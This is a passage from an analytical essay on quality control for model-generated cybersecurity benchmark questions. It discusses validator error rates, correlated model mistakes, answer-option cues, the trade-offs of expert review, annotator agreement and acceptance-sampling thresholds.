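Almost half of the rejected drafts were good, but this hardly matters when a replacement costs two cents. Reviewers have 175 fewer drafts to read, which saves about ten hours at CSEBenchmark's pace of 3.5 minutes per question. The 60 faulty questions that remain are a larger problem than the good drafts lost, especially if experts check only a sample.

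Accuracy is a misleading measure of such a validator. This one judges 855 of the 1,000 drafts correctly, but a program that approved every draft would judge 850 correctly. *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* (2026) found the same problem in grammar tests, where each question is a pair of sentences, one of which should be better than the other. Validators that had to choose a sentence almost always chose the one the benchmark labelled as better. On one test set, their agreement with human judges was above 90%, but they found only 38–46% of the faulty pairs. Validators that rated each sentence separately missed fewer faults on another test set but raised more false alarms.

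Model judges do somewhat better at spotting badly written questions, though accuracy varies a lot between models. *BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026) compared 23 models' judgments with human labels on 19 rules for writing multiple-choice questions, such as having one right answer and avoiding vague terms. The most accurate model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, matched 82% of the labels, whereas always answering "no flaw" would have matched 74%. Llama 3.1 70B, a predecessor of one of RedSage-Bench's two validators, matched 64%.

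*Healthy LLMs?* (Harris, Grayson and colleagues, 2025) gives a better measurement of a whole validation step, using a public health benchmark that the UK Health Security Agency built from government guidance. The team deliberately accepted many false alarms because new drafts were easy to generate. On a test set from an early version of the pipeline, the validator flagged 44% of the questions, and removing them would have cut the fault rate from about 16% to 8%. If these figures refer to the same questions, the validator caught roughly 70% of the faulty ones and rejected almost 40% of the good ones.

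In the final run, the validator removed only 1,226 of 15,666 drafts. People then reviewed 800 randomly selected questions from the finished benchmark and judged 5.5% of them ambiguous or invalid, mostly because a distractor was as good as the keyed answer. Harris and colleagues say the validator mattered less by then because better prompts and a newer generator model had already greatly improved the drafts. The study is about health guidance, and the test set was small, but no security benchmark described so far has comparable figures for its validator.

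### Why a related model may miss the same faults

Running the validator from the example a second time would probably catch a smaller share of faults than the first run did, because a model that overlooked a wrong key once will often overlook it again for the same reason. If the second run did catch 60% of the remaining faults, 24 would be left among about 713 questions, a fault rate of 3.4%.

A validator from the same model family as the generator has much the same weakness. Related models are trained on similar data, so if the generator misinterprets a tool's `-r` option as "recursive", the validator may make the same mistake and confirm the wrong answer key. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models share more errors if they have the same developer or base architecture. This risk applies to RedSage-Bench, where the same two models served as both generators and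 validators.

Using another company's model should only partly help, because the same study found that more accurate models also make more of the same errors. *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* (2026) gives an idea of how large this overlap is for questions about images. When two of its three models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 64–74% of the time, compared with 26–27% when questions were paired at random.

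A validator from the same model family as the generator is still worth using. Harris and colleagues used Llama 3 70B to check drafts from Llama 3.3 70B, and their early test also paired Llama models. A second reading can reveal a missing detail or a second correct option even if both models learned the same information, but factual errors that both models share are harder to catch this way. It may help to have the validator answer the question before it receives the answer key, so that its answer can't simply follow the generator's explanation.

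### Answers that give themselves away

A question with a correct key can still be a poor test if the options reveal the answer. Here is an invented example:

> Why might an attacker rename a malicious program "svchost.exe"?
>
> A. To save disk space.
> B. To make it look like a normal Windows process to an administrator who checks what is running.
> C. To make it run faster.
> D. To improve the screen resolution.

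B is by far the longest option and the only one about hiding, so someone who knows nothing about Windows could choose it. CSEBenchmark's reviewers found 216 questions whose distractors were too simple or obvious. *Enhancing Student Learning with LLM-Generated Retrieval Practice Questions* also reports easy distractors, as well as hints in the question and options in inconsistent formats.

The easiest way to check whether the answer options give away the correct one is to run a program that always picks the longest. With four options and one correct answer, it should score about 25% if length is unrelated to correctness. On 1,000 questions, the standard error is about 1.4 percentage points, so a score of 35% would be a clear sign that the correct options tend to be longer. Authors can then shorten the correct options or write longer distractors.

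Authors can look for less obvious clues by giving a model the options without the question. A score well above chance suggests a flaw, though Balepur and colleagues point out that it isn't always a problem. In one of their examples, the options are Styrofoam plates, motor oil, medicine and a soda can. A model may take a shortcut and choose the can because it is the only drink, or it may infer that the question is about recycling and use its knowledge to answer correctly. To distinguish these cases, their tool also has the model guess the question, and flags a shortcut if the model picks the right option but guesses a different question.

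Shuffling the answer options doesn't remove clues such as length. Wang and colleagues moved the correct answer through all four positions and gave credit only if the model was right every time. Even with a single attempt per position, random guessing would succeed on only one question in 256, and a model that favours the letter A gains no advantage. But if the correct answer is the longest option, a model that chooses by length would still pass, because moving the answer doesn't change its length.

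Questions that come with a document need another test, in which the model gets the question and options but not the document. If it scores 45% with the threat report and 40% without it, most of its score comes from general knowledge or clues in the options, and the benchmark reveals little about how well it reads reports. The test doesn't apply to recall questions, which the model is meant to answer without the source. Deason and colleagues describe no such test for CyberSOCEval. One would be particularly useful for the malware questions, as the process-injection question in their made-up example suggests.

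### Random guessing as a baseline

Deason and colleagues calculate what a model would score by guessing blindly. Under all-or-nothing scoring, their lower estimates are 0.63% for the malware questions and 1.7% for the threat-report questions. Other ways of guessing raise these to 4.3% and 2.9%.

The 1.7% assumes six options per question and a guesser who first picks at random how many options to select, from one to six, and then picks a random set of that size. If the key has $K$ options, the guesser picks the right number with probability 1/6 and then the right set with probability $1/\binom{6}{K}$. The chance of full credit is therefore

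$$\frac{1}{6}\cdot\frac{1}{\binom{6}{K}}.$$

For a key with one option, this is 1/36, and for a key with two options, it is 1/90. Weighting these by how often each kind of key occurs gives

$$\frac{1}{588}\left(\frac{201}{36}+\frac{256}{90}+\frac{113}{120}+\frac{12}{90}+\frac{2}{36}+\frac{4}{6}\right)\approx 1.74\%.$$

The upper estimate of 2.9% comes from always selecting two options, the most common number of correct answers. Always selecting one option is a better blind strategy. It would be right on a sixth of the 201 questions with a single correct answer, for a score of 5.7%, or slightly more in practice because many questions have fewer than six options. Deason and colleagues did include this strategy for the malware questions, where it gives the 4.3%.

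Random guessing is a weak baseline for models that score around 50% on the threat reports. A model that uses general knowledge to rule out half of the options can do far better than random guessing without reading the report, and only a trial without the report would show how much better.

### Why keeping only hard questions concentrates the errors

Keeping only the draft questions that a strong model gets wrong makes a benchmark harder by removing easy questions. It also selects for questions with wrong answer keys, because a correct answer to such a question is marked wrong.

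Keeping only the questions a model fails can raise the share of wrong answer keys. Suppose 50 of 1,000 questions have wrong keys, and a model answers 90% of the 950 sound questions correctly and matches 10% of the wrong keys. It fails 95 sound questions and 45 with wrong keys, so the filter raises the share of wrong keys from 5% to 32%. With a better model that answers 98% of the sound questions correctly, only 19 of them remain beside the 45 with wrong keys, and the share rises to 70%.

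*From Small to Large* (2026) found a similar concentration in a medical benchmark, where all twelve tested models missed the same 107 questions. At least eight models gave the same answer to 94 of these. An audit of the 94 by Claude Opus 5.5, with a second reviewer instructed to defend the answer key, found 59 faulty, so at least 55% of the 107 were faulty by its count. The audit relied on models, so it may share some of their mistakes, but the auditor did not see the tested models' answers.

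CyberSOCEval's category validator uses a different difficulty filter, rejecting questions that the source report answers directly. A wrong answer rarely appears in the report, so a question with a wrong answer key usually passes this filter, and the validator has to detect the error some other way.

Harder distractors can have the same side effect. MMLU-Pro, a more difficult version of MMLU, added model-written distractors. Balepur and colleagues found that these lowered scores as intended but also introduced implausible distractors and questions with more than one correct answer. Some of the added difficulty may therefore come from faulty questions.

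The opposite filter also has a drawback. A validator that rejects every draft whose answer key differs from its own answer will remove sound questions that it answers incorrectly, and these tend to be the hard ones.

The pattern of wrong answers can help separate hard questions from faulty ones. For a mathematics benchmark, *The CompMath-MCQ Dataset* (2026) counts how many of the models that miss a question choose the same wrong option. If they choose different wrong options, the question may just be hard, but if they tend to choose the same one, the key may be wrong or the question ambiguous. A distractor that exploits a common misconception would produce the same result. A person still has to decide which it is, so authors should send any question that strong models get wrong to the experts before adding it to the benchmark.

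## How experts review and correct the drafts

After drafts pass the automatic checks, someone with security knowledge still has to decide whether their answer keys are right. Some authors have experts read each question and its key and edit whatever is wrong. Others have experts answer the questions without seeing the key, then have a second person look into any answer that differs from it. These two methods tend to miss different faults.

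### Reading with the key or answering blind

For CyberSOCEval, Deason and colleagues had security experts check every question and its answer for relevance, accuracy and suitable difficulty, and edit them where necessary. Showing reviewers the answer suits questions about long documents such as malware logs, because reviewers can use the answer key and the generator model's explanation to find the relevant lines. An expert answering without the key would have to find those lines unaided. Such experts would also often disagree with the key on questions with several correct options, since they would have to match it on every option.

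For CSEBenchmark, Wang and colleagues had annotators with security expertise answer all 11,468 draft questions. If an annotator's answer differed from the key, a senior expert reviewed the question. Bhusal, Alam and colleagues (2024) used a similar procedure for *SECURE*, a benchmark on industrial control systems, the computers that run power plants and factories. Master's and doctoral students in computer security labelled the questions GPT-4o had drafted, and a more experienced annotator settled any conflict with GPT-4o's key.

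Wang and colleagues also withheld the source text, so that its errors could not influence the annotators. While checking CyberMetric, Tihanyi and colleagues found incorrect information in some reputable sources, which they confirmed with several experts. A reviewer who checks an answer key against a faulty source will approve a key that repeats the source's error. A reviewer with the source open may also overlook missing context, because they already know which product or standard the question is about. But without the source, a reviewer can't tell whether the question misrepresents it.

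| Fault | Reading with the key and the source | Answering blind, without the source |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong key | Easy to miss if the key sounds plausible | Causes a mismatch, unless the expert makes the same mistake |
| Second correct option | Easy to miss unless the reviewer tests every option | Causes a mismatch only if the expert picks the other option |
| Missing context | Easy to miss, because the source fills the gap | Usually obvious |
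| Error in the source | The key looks well supported | Causes a mismatch if the expert knows better |
| Question misrepresents the source | A comparison reveals it | Hard to detect |
| Obvious distractors | Visible if the reviewer looks for them | No mismatch, so the expert has to comment |

Blind answering cannot reveal a mistake that the expert and the key share. This could happen with a question that Tihanyi and colleagues asked models, about how often people should change their passwords. Many older guidelines required a change every 30 days, and most models gave that answer, but the US standards body NIST now advises against regular changes. A generator model working from an old manual would write "every 30 days" as the key, and an expert who trained with the same manual might choose it too. Because the answers match, the question would never reach the senior expert.

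Reviewers can also miss a second correct option. If two of the four options are correct and the expert has no preference between them, the expert's choice will match the key half the time, so checking only whether the letters match would miss about half of these faults. Experts need a way to report that more than one option is correct.

Blind answering also fails if the annotator asks a language model for the answer. Tihanyi and colleagues gave 30 volunteers an 80-question test to take without aids. Two with no security experience scored 84% and 88%, about as high as the best specialists. They had used GPT-3.5, which had also drafted the questions, and 92% of their wrong answers matched the model's. These volunteers were taking the test rather than reviewing it, but an annotator who used the generator model this way would confirm its mistakes.

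### Whether seeing an answer sways the reviewer

Anchoring is the tendency of early information to pull later judgements towards it. A reviewer who sees the answer key first could be anchored by it. The experiments described here are only indirect evidence, because they had people label texts rather than review exam questions.

The largest is *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), with 410 crowdworkers and more than 7,000 annotations. The researchers registered their plan in advance and compared people who saw a language model's suggested labels with people who did not. The suggestions did not make the work faster, but they made the annotators more confident and moved their labels towards the model's. The shift also made models look better. When the researchers scored models against the assisted labels instead of labels from unassisted people, the F1 score for some labels rose by as much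 as 0.56. (F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines how many cases of a label the model finds with how often it is right when it assigns the label.)

The effect on security experts may well be smaller, because the crowdworkers had subjective tasks, while an expert can look up a command-line option in the manual. The expert has less to check the suggested answer against when the question is a judgement call, such as whether a hospital should reset its passwords after a break-in. The rise in confidence is a concern in either case, because it makes a reviewer's certainty weak evidence that the answer key is right.

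In *The LLM Effect* (2024), the two annotators who worked with model-suggested labels questioned them at first. They found some labels too broad and thought the model reacted too strongly to particular words.

Showing annotators the model's answer only after they have made their own judgement can reduce anchoring. *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a study on inferring speakers' traits from what they say, used this order, and an expert then reviewed the cases where the annotators and the model disagreed. In these cases, the labels that annotators had assigned were usually correct, but for many labels they had missed about half of the instances. The model caught some of the missed instances, such as an Italian remark that something "doesn't look vegetarian", which suggests that the speaker is vegetarian. The annotators probably missed a smaller share overall, since the reviewed cases were selected for disagreement.

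The same order would work for exam questions. The expert answers first, then sees the answer key and its explanation and can change the answer. The software stores both versions. This preserves an independent judgement, while still letting the expert notice something they overlooked when they read the explanation. Checking the key should add little time, because the expert has already read the question.

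### What the reviewers of CSEBenchmark found

Wang and colleagues report the faults in unusual detail. The reviewers found problems in 1,726 of the 11,468 drafts, or 15.1%:

| Fault | Questions | Share of drafts | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak relevance to the knowledge point | 397 | 3.5% | Removed |
| Wrong key | 384 | 3.3% | Key replaced |
| Several correct options | 298 | 2.6% | New distractors from a model |
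| Missing context | 261 | 2.3% | Context added or key replaced |
| Distractors too simple or obvious | 216 | 1.9% | New distractors from a model |
| No correct option | 149 | 1.3% | Context added or key replaced |
| Duplicate | 14 | 0.1% | Removed |
| Wrong type of question | 7 | 0.1% | Removed |
| Total | 1,726 | 15.1% | 1,308 corrected, 418 removed |

The removals left the 11,050 questions of the published benchmark.

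In 831 drafts, or 7.2%, the answer key was wrong, more than one option was correct, or none was. These faults can make the scoring program reject a good answer. Missing context can do the same, and counting drafts with that fault brings the share to 9.5%. The remaining 634 faults make the exam less useful but don't necessarily make the key wrong. An expert's answer wouldn't reveal obvious distractors, because it would still match the key, so the annotators must also have commented on the questions. Wang and colleagues do mention using their feedback to add missing context.

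SECURE's reviewers found fewer faults in multiple-choice questions than CSEBenchmark's did. They removed 29 questions and repaired 13 in a set based on ATT&CK, and removed 36 in a set based on CWE, which is about 4% of each set. In a third set, of true-or-false statements about vulnerabilities published in 2024, they removed 32 and repaired 22, or almost 12%. Some of these statements could not be settled from the accompanying vulnerability record. Bhusal and colleagues mention unanswerable questions and questions with several correct options, but not weak distractors or irrelevance, so CSEBenchmark's 9.5% is a fairer comparison than its 15.1%. Even then, the gap may reflect differences in the material, the generator models or the reviewers' strictness.

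Correcting a question can introduce a new fault. For each of the 514 drafts with several correct options or poor distractors, Wang and colleagues had a language model write three new distractors, meant to be similar to the correct answer but wrong. They don't describe a second review. If the model made these two kinds of mistake as often as in the original drafts, about 13 of the rewritten questions would have a second correct option and 10 would have poor distractors. The true numbers could be higher, because a model had already failed to write good distractors for these questions, and a close imitation of a correct answer may also be correct. Even if one in five rewritten questions were faulty, that would be about 100 questions, less than 1% of the benchmark. Having someone answer all 514 again would take about 30 hours at the original pace.

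The conference's reviewers objected that it was unclear whether the exam measures what human analysts know. Wang and colleagues agreed that this was worth testing but replied that a survey of experts would take too much time and money. However, their annotators had already answered every draft question, so the share of first answers that matched the corrected keys would have given at least a rough human score. The paper also does not report how many mismatches reached the senior expert or how often the senior expert sided with the model.

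### Review time and CyberMetric's verified questions

Reviewing CSEBenchmark took 672 hours, including the senior expert's work, or an average of 3.5 minutes per draft. In that time, a reviewer can answer most recall questions and look up a few facts, but cannot research every option.

CyberMetric's 200 hours are harder to interpret. Spread over its 10,000 questions, they come to 1.2 minutes each. If they had all gone into the 500-question set, they would come to 24 minutes each. Neither figure describes what happened, as the steps in Tihanyi and colleagues' paper show:

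1. GPT-3.5 drafted 11,000 questions, and another model, Falcon-180B, removed 1.7% of them for errors in language or meaning.
2. Experts spent over 30 hours removing another 2.3%, which left 10,560. If they read every question, they had about ten seconds for each. They checked for relevance and clear English, and nobody had yet checked the keys.
3. A grammar model and Falcon-180B found language errors and questions that referred to missing figures or tables. After repairs and removals, 10,470 questions remained.
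4. GPT-4, GPT-4o and a Mistral model judged whether each key was correct, and experts reviewed every question that these models flagged. This step, which also removed some redundant questions, took more than 200 hours and left exactly 10,000.
5. For the 80-question and 500-question sets, a panel of specialists verified all the answers.

Tihanyi and colleagues don't say how many questions the models flagged, so the time spent on each is unknown. If the models flagged a tenth of the 10,470 questions, the experts had about 11 minutes for each. If the models flagged a third, the experts had about 3.5 minutes for each, as in CSEBenchmark.

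Every question went through several checks, but experts fully verified only the sets of 80 and 500. They also worked on the set of 10,000, but for most of its questions only other models checked the answer key. Later papers give conflicting, partly correct accounts of this work. According to *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025), a review of benchmarks and AI agents, each question went through extensive error checking, with over 200 hours of expert validation. The *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-Base-8B Technical Report* treats the sets with more than 500 questions as purely model-generated and uses the 500-question set for that reason. The choice was sound, but the reason understates the human work on the larger sets.

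Some of the confusion comes from the original paper. Tihanyi and colleagues count the whole set as verified in the overview, but in the limitations section they say only that experts validated "most of the questions". Even "most" is hard to reconcile with the procedure they describe, unless the models flagged more than half of the questions or the ten-second screening counts as validation. They estimate that 2–3% of the questions in the large set, or 200 to 300, still have faults.

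Tihanyi and colleagues also compare models' scores on the large set with their scores on the verified sets. They argue that a gap of, say, 30 percentage points would have suggested that many answer keys were wrong. They found no gap that large; GPT-4o, for example, scored 93.4% on the 500 questions and 88.9% on the 10,000. This rules out only a very high error rate, since a few hundred wrong keys would lower a good model's score by just a few points. They attribute part of the drop to the large set's higher share of questions about recent guidelines, which is also plausible.

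### How often two reviewers agree

Comparing two reviewers' verdicts on the same questions shows how much the result depends on the reviewer. *DRBENCHER* (Lee, Fernandez Astudillo and Florian, 2026) reports this comparison for 159 of 354 questions that require both web research and a calculation. Security is only one of the benchmark's five fields. The annotators had at least five years' experience in evaluating question-answering systems or labelling language data, but were not necessarily specialists in those fields. They saw each question with its answer, the calculation and supporting Wikipedia articles, and judged it correct or incorrect.

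They gave the same verdict on 76% of these. This raw agreement can be misleading, because two people who approve almost everything will mostly agree even if they reject questions at random. Krippendorff's alpha corrects for this:

$$\alpha = 1-\frac{D_o}{D_e}.$$

Here $D_o$ is the share of questions on which the reviewers disagree, and $D_e$ is the share on which they would disagree if someone shuffled all their verdicts at random. Alpha is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

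| Field | Alpha | Same verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Security | 0.56 | 9 of 11 questions |
| History | 0.43 | 26 of 30 questions |
| Finance | 0.36 | 27 of 39 questions |
| Geophysics | 0.25 | 37 of 47 questions |
| Biochemistry | 0.10 | 22 of 32 questions |
| All five fields | 0.30 | 121 of 159 questions |

Finance and biochemistry show why the correction matters. The annotators disagreed on about 31% of the questions in both fields, but alpha is much lower for biochemistry. The published figures imply that 38% of the verdicts in finance were rejections, compared with 22% in biochemistry. Shuffled verdicts would then disagree on 48% of the finance questions but only 35% of the biochemistry questions, so

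$$\alpha_{\text{finance}} = 1-\frac{0.308}{0.480}\approx 0.36, \qquad \alpha_{\text{biochemistry}} = 1-\frac{0.313}{0.347}\approx 0.10.$$

The biochemistry annotators thus did only slightly better than chance at picking out the same faulty questions.

Security has the highest alpha, 0.56, but this means little with only 11 questions. The figures are consistent with the annotators both accepting seven questions, both rejecting two and disagreeing on two. If one annotator had accepted one of the two rejected questions, alpha would have dropped to 0.26.

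Lee and colleagues correctly note that a low fault rate makes alpha sensitive to a few borderline verdicts. They argue that the low value reflects a difficult task and not unreliable data, but the disagreement is substantial even in the raw counts. The table implies that both annotators rejected only 18 questions and disagreed on another 38. With a single reviewer, whether those 38 were kept would have depended on which annotator read them. Seeing the answer may also have made the annotators agree more often than if they had answered blind.

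Of the 38 disagreements, 33 involved ambiguity, facts that the generator model had invented or overstated, or both. For instance, a question may say that an organism produces a chemical compound when the database records only that the compound was found in it. One reviewer may accept this as a paraphrase and another may reject it. Outdated data, which is easier to verify, caused only four disagreements. Lee and colleagues suggest that specialists would help most with questions like those in biochemistry, where the annotators were least sure of the facts.

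A common rule of thumb is that labels with an alpha below 0.667 are too unreliable to use without further review. The first author therefore reviewed all the verdicts, checked the evidence, recorded a reason for each final decision, and found 86 of the 354 questions faulty. Using a single adjudicator makes the standard more consistent, but the result depends on that person's strictness. The same is true of CSEBenchmark's senior expert, and that expert saw only some of the questions. Wang and colleagues report no agreement statistic. Giving a few hundred questions to two annotators would have let them estimate how many faults a single reader misses.

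### Why a low human score does not identify faulty questions

Some authors also have people answer the benchmark questions. For SECURE, Bhusal and colleagues recruited seven doctoral students and seven industry professionals with two to ten years' experience. Each answered 75 questions and marked their confidence as high or low.

| SECURE set | Average score | Average confidence | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
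| ATT&CK, multiple choice | 77% | 76% | 25 minutes |
| CWE, multiple choice | 78% | 81% | 23 minutes |
| Vulnerability records, true or false | 68% | 72% | 30 minutes |

The 68% score on the true-or-false set overstates what participants knew, since guessing alone would give 50%. They would score 68% if they knew the answer to 36% of the statements and guessed the rest. The same calculation gives about 70% for the multiple-choice sets. Most participants found the true-or-false set difficult because they had to study a vulnerability record before judging each statement, and they spent only about a minute per question.

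But wrong keys could also lower the score. If $a$ is the participants' real accuracy on true-or-false statements and $f$ is the share of wrong keys, the expected score is

$$(1-f)\,a+f\,(1-a).$$

The second term accounts for participants who get credit for misjudging a statement whose key is wrong. Because of this, the average score alone can't show how often participants were right. A score of 68% means they were right 68% of the time if no keys are wrong, but 80% of the time if a fifth of the keys are wrong.

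The models' scores make it unlikely that a fifth of the answer keys are wrong. GPT-4 matched 87.6% of the keys in this set, and Llama 3 70B matched 85.2%. If a fifth were wrong, a model could score above 80% only by giving some of the same wrong answers. GPT-4 might do so because it is closely related to GPT-4o, which drafted the questions, but this is less likely for Llama.

Examining individual questions doesn't always settle the matter either. Bhusal and colleagues discuss two that almost all of their seven models got wrong. One states that a vulnerability in PyMySQL, a database library, comes from improper handling of JSON *values*. JSON is a data format that stores values under named keys. All seven models called the statement true, but according to the vulnerability record, the problem is with the *keys*. The question is picky but sound, and anyone can confirm the answer by reading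 the record.

The other question asks for the main purpose of setting up a rogue master, a device that impersonates the controller of an industrial network. Only GPT-4 chose the keyed answer, "sending legitimate control messages to devices". Bhusal and colleagues suggest that the word "legitimate" misled the other models. It could mislead a specialist too, because the messages are legitimate only in form. An impostor might also want to do what one of the distractors describes, "intercepting internal communications". The key is therefore open to dispute, although the question passed the annotators' review.

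Experts can also do badly on questions whose keys a panel has verified. On CyberMetric's 80-question set, the 19 volunteers with security experience averaged 72%. The test covers so many subjects that few people know them all. At most a quarter of the volunteers answered each of the five hardest questions correctly, which is no better than guessing. One of these, about the requirements for an obscure encryption scheme, is clearly difficult. Another is "What is the purpose of implementing monitoring systems?" Any practitioner could name several purposes, so the low score may come from overlapping options. The published list leaves out the options, so readers can't check this.

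A better test would be to let the same people retry the questions they missed, with the source and plenty of time. They should then get most of the hard questions right, but their careful answers would still conflict with a wrong key. Reviewers could start with the questions that people got wrong despite being confident on the first attempt, since those are more likely to have a faulty key than the ones where people said they were unsure. This would require the individual confidence ratings, which Bhusal and colleagues collected but published only as an average for each set.

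## Setting a quality threshold and deciding when to stop

Expert review corrects questions and also shows how often the generator model makes mistakes. Authors can then fix the pipeline and draft again, or decide that the questions are good enough. Deason and colleagues repeated this cycle several times for CyberSOCEval. In each round, people reviewed the drafts and edited individual questions, and the team changed the pipeline to prevent the problems they had found. They stopped when the pipeline's output "achieved our target threshold for quality".

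They never state the threshold. They mention another for the questions drafted from chains of relationships, which they sampled and checked until the output met "our thresholds for statistically significant test item accuracy". This may mean they tested whether the share of correct questions was above some minimum, but they don't give the minimum or the sample size.

In the paper's introduction, the team promises an appendix on the manual review protocol and on the smallest score difference that the benchmark can reliably detect. The seven appendices in the November 2025 version cover neither. Meta's online documentation for the two tests, *Threat Intelligence Reasoning* and *Malware Analysis*, only explains how to run them and read the output. Experts checked every question, so the review may well have been strict, but readers can't tell whether the team stopped at a fault rate of 1% or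 10%.

*CyberMaskQA* (2026) describes a similar loop for a smaller security benchmark, with more visible results. It reports that people checked all 260 generated questions by hand, corrected the flawed ones and removed ten. They also noted common errors to improve later rounds of drafting. The fault rate of the drafts was at least 3.8%, which counts only the ten removed questions and not the corrected ones.

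A somewhat arbitrary threshold can still be worth publishing. *Auditing the Audit* (2026), which proposes checks for benchmark auditors, calls its own cut-offs engineering choices and tests whether other values would change the conclusions.

### What a threshold needs to specify

A threshold such as "at most 2% faulty" needs a list of the faults that count. In *ICAT* (2026), a benchmark on predicting physical dangers in homes, laboratories and factories, three certified safety experts judged 300 cases by three criteria. By majority vote, 92.7% of the cases contained enough information, 91.0% had a physically justified outcome and 88.0% had an appropriate severity rating. Only 83.7% met all three criteria. The benchmark would therefore pass an 85% threshold applied to each criterion separately but fail one applied to all three together.

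Average quality ratings can hide the most important fault, a wrong answer key. *ChemExplain* (2026), a chemistry benchmark, publishes an acceptance threshold of 4.0 for its quality score. Eight chemists rated 600 accepted questions, and every question passed. But when the same chemists answered the questions blind, fewer than five of the eight chose the keyed answer on 36 questions (6%). Some of these may just be hard, but the quality score alone would not have flagged them for review.

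Authors also need to say whether the threshold applies to the drafts or to the edited questions. Deason and colleagues seem to apply theirs to the drafts, since they refer to the output of the generation pipeline. If 5% of the drafts are faulty and experts then find and properly repair 80% of the faults, 1% of the published questions are faulty. Readers can use a draft threshold to judge the published set only if they also know how many faults the experts miss.

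If reviewers check only a sample, they have to choose it at random. Berriche and colleagues ran an automated checker on questions whose keys conflicted with models' answers, and it flagged 23.8% of those keys as wrong. They don't apply this rate to whole benchmarks because they had selected the questions for that conflict. Fixing the sample before review starts also helps, because authors then can't swap out awkward questions or stop checking after a run of questions without errors. *MisleadQA* (2026), which presents a benchmark with misleading background texts, did this for its audit of 150 questions.

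Reviewers would save reading time by checking every question on a few threat reports, but faults may cluster by report, as the tested models' mistakes may. If faults do cluster, reviewers would learn less from 150 questions on 12 reports than from 150 drawn from all 45.

Few authors plan how many items to check. *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild* (2023) surveyed papers that introduced text datasets, and only 18% of those with human annotation reported an error rate. None of the papers justified the sample size, which was often a round number such as 100 or 200. If reviewers check 100 items and find 5% faulty, the margin of error is about 4 percentage points, so the true rate could be from 1% to 9%. The survey recommends checking at least 500 items, which narrows the margin to about 2 points.

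A large sample doesn't help if reviewers miss errors. The survey describes TACRED, a dataset of sentences labelled with the relationships they express. Its creators checked 300 items and estimated an error rate of 6.7%, but a later team inspected the whole dataset and found 23.9%. Chance can't explain this gap, although the survey presents it as a case for larger samples. At a true rate of 23.9%, a random sample of 300 should contain about 72 errors, and the creators found about 20. Their reviewers must have missed many errors or used a more lenient definition of an error.

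### How many clean questions are enough

Factories have long used acceptance sampling to decide whether to accept a batch of goods without inspecting every item. *On Efficient and Statistical Quality Estimation for Data Annotation* (Klie, Haladjian and colleagues, 2024) applies this method to datasets. Dataset builders first choose a fault rate they would be happy with and a higher one they would not tolerate. They then choose how often they are willing to wrongly reject a batch at the lower rate and wrongly accept one at the higher rate. These four numbers determine how many items to check and how many faults to allow.

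In the more relaxed of Klie and colleagues' two settings for acceptance sampling, a batch with 2% faults should fail at most 5% of the time, and a batch with 5% faults should pass at most 20% of the time. For a large batch, checking 230 questions and allowing up to eight faults would meet both conditions. Acceptance sampling can need up to 50% fewer checks than estimating the fault rate with similar guarantees, especially if reviewers stop as soon as the result is clear. However, it gives only a pass or fail result, not a precise fault rate.

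The simplest plan allows no faults at all. Suppose the true fault rate is 2%. Each randomly chosen question is then sound with probability 0.98, and the chance that $n$ questions are all sound is $0.98^n$. To be 95% confident that the rate is below 2%, the authors need a sample so large that this chance is at most 5%:

$$0.98^n \le 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.98} \approx 148.3.$$

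So 149 clean questions are enough. For other sample sizes, the limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of clean questions, which is about 1% for 300 questions.

At CSEBenchmark's pace of 3.5 minutes per question, checking 149 questions would take about nine hours. The drawback is that good pipelines often fail. A pipeline with a fault rate of 1%, half the limit, would produce 149 clean questions only 22% of the time. Allowing a fault or two while keeping the same confidence requires a larger sample, but gives a good pipeline a better chance:

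| Faults allowed | Questions to check | Chance that a pipeline with 1% faults passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 149 | 22% |
| 1 | 236 | 32% |
| 2 | 313 | 39% |

The formula treats the supply of questions as unlimited, which suits a pipeline that can always draft more. A finished benchmark has a fixed number of questions, so each one checked leaves fewer that could be faulty. Klie and colleagues therefore recommend an exact calculation for sampling without replacement. If reviewers found no faults in a random sample of 129 of the 588 threat-report questions, they could conclude with 95% confidence that the whole set has fewer than 12 faults.

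Both calculations assume that reviewers notice every fault in the sample. If they notice only 70%, 149 apparently clean questions support a limit of 2.9%, not 2%.

For *SALUTE* (2026), a benchmark on military subjects, five practitioners from a defence company assessed 400 randomly chosen questions, and all 400 met the acceptance rule. Taken at face value, this supports a failure rate below about 0.75%. But on some criteria, as many as 13% of the experts' judgements were "fail". The perfect result therefore depends heavily on how the rule combines the judgements, and a stricter rule could have rejected some of the questions.

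### Passing by trying again

In a loop like CyberSOCEval's, the authors test the pipeline again after every repair, and each test is another chance to pass by luck. A pipeline with a fault rate of exactly 2% passes the 149-question test 4.9% of the time. If the authors test it up to three times, the chance that it passes at least once is

$$1-(1-0.049)^3 \approx 14\%.$$

With ten attempts, it reaches 40%. These figures assume that the repairs between attempts have no effect. Repairs may well help, but the test is meant to check whether they did.

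The simplest protection is to fix the number of attempts in advance and make each test stricter. With at most three attempts, the authors could require 203 clean questions each time. A pipeline at the 2% limit would then have a 1.7% chance of passing any single test and just under a 5% chance of passing at least one of the three. If it fails all three, the authors can still publish the questions after a full expert review and report the measured fault rate instead of claiming that they met the threshold.

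Each attempt also needs a fresh sample. The team has already changed the prompts to fix faults in the old questions, so a good result on those questions may show only that the pipeline now avoids those mistakes.

Removing the faulty cases found in a sample does not fix faults in the rest of the benchmark. In *ICAT*, 49 of the 300 audited cases failed at least one criterion. Removing them would leave 860 cases, but *ICAT* warns against calling these wholly expert-validated, because 609 of them were never audited. If the audited cases are typical, about 100 of those 609 would also fail.

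*SWE-Time* (2026), a programming benchmark, reports its audit well. Reviewers re-examined 100 accepted cases, found a problem with the reference answer in one and could not reach a verdict on two. The team replaced all three but still reports the original result, which is the best evidence about the roughly 930 cases outside the audit. It also reports the two undecided cases separately. Counting them as faulty would raise the error rate from 1% to 3%, so a team using a 2% threshold would need a rule for undecided cases.

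### Estimating the faults that nobody found

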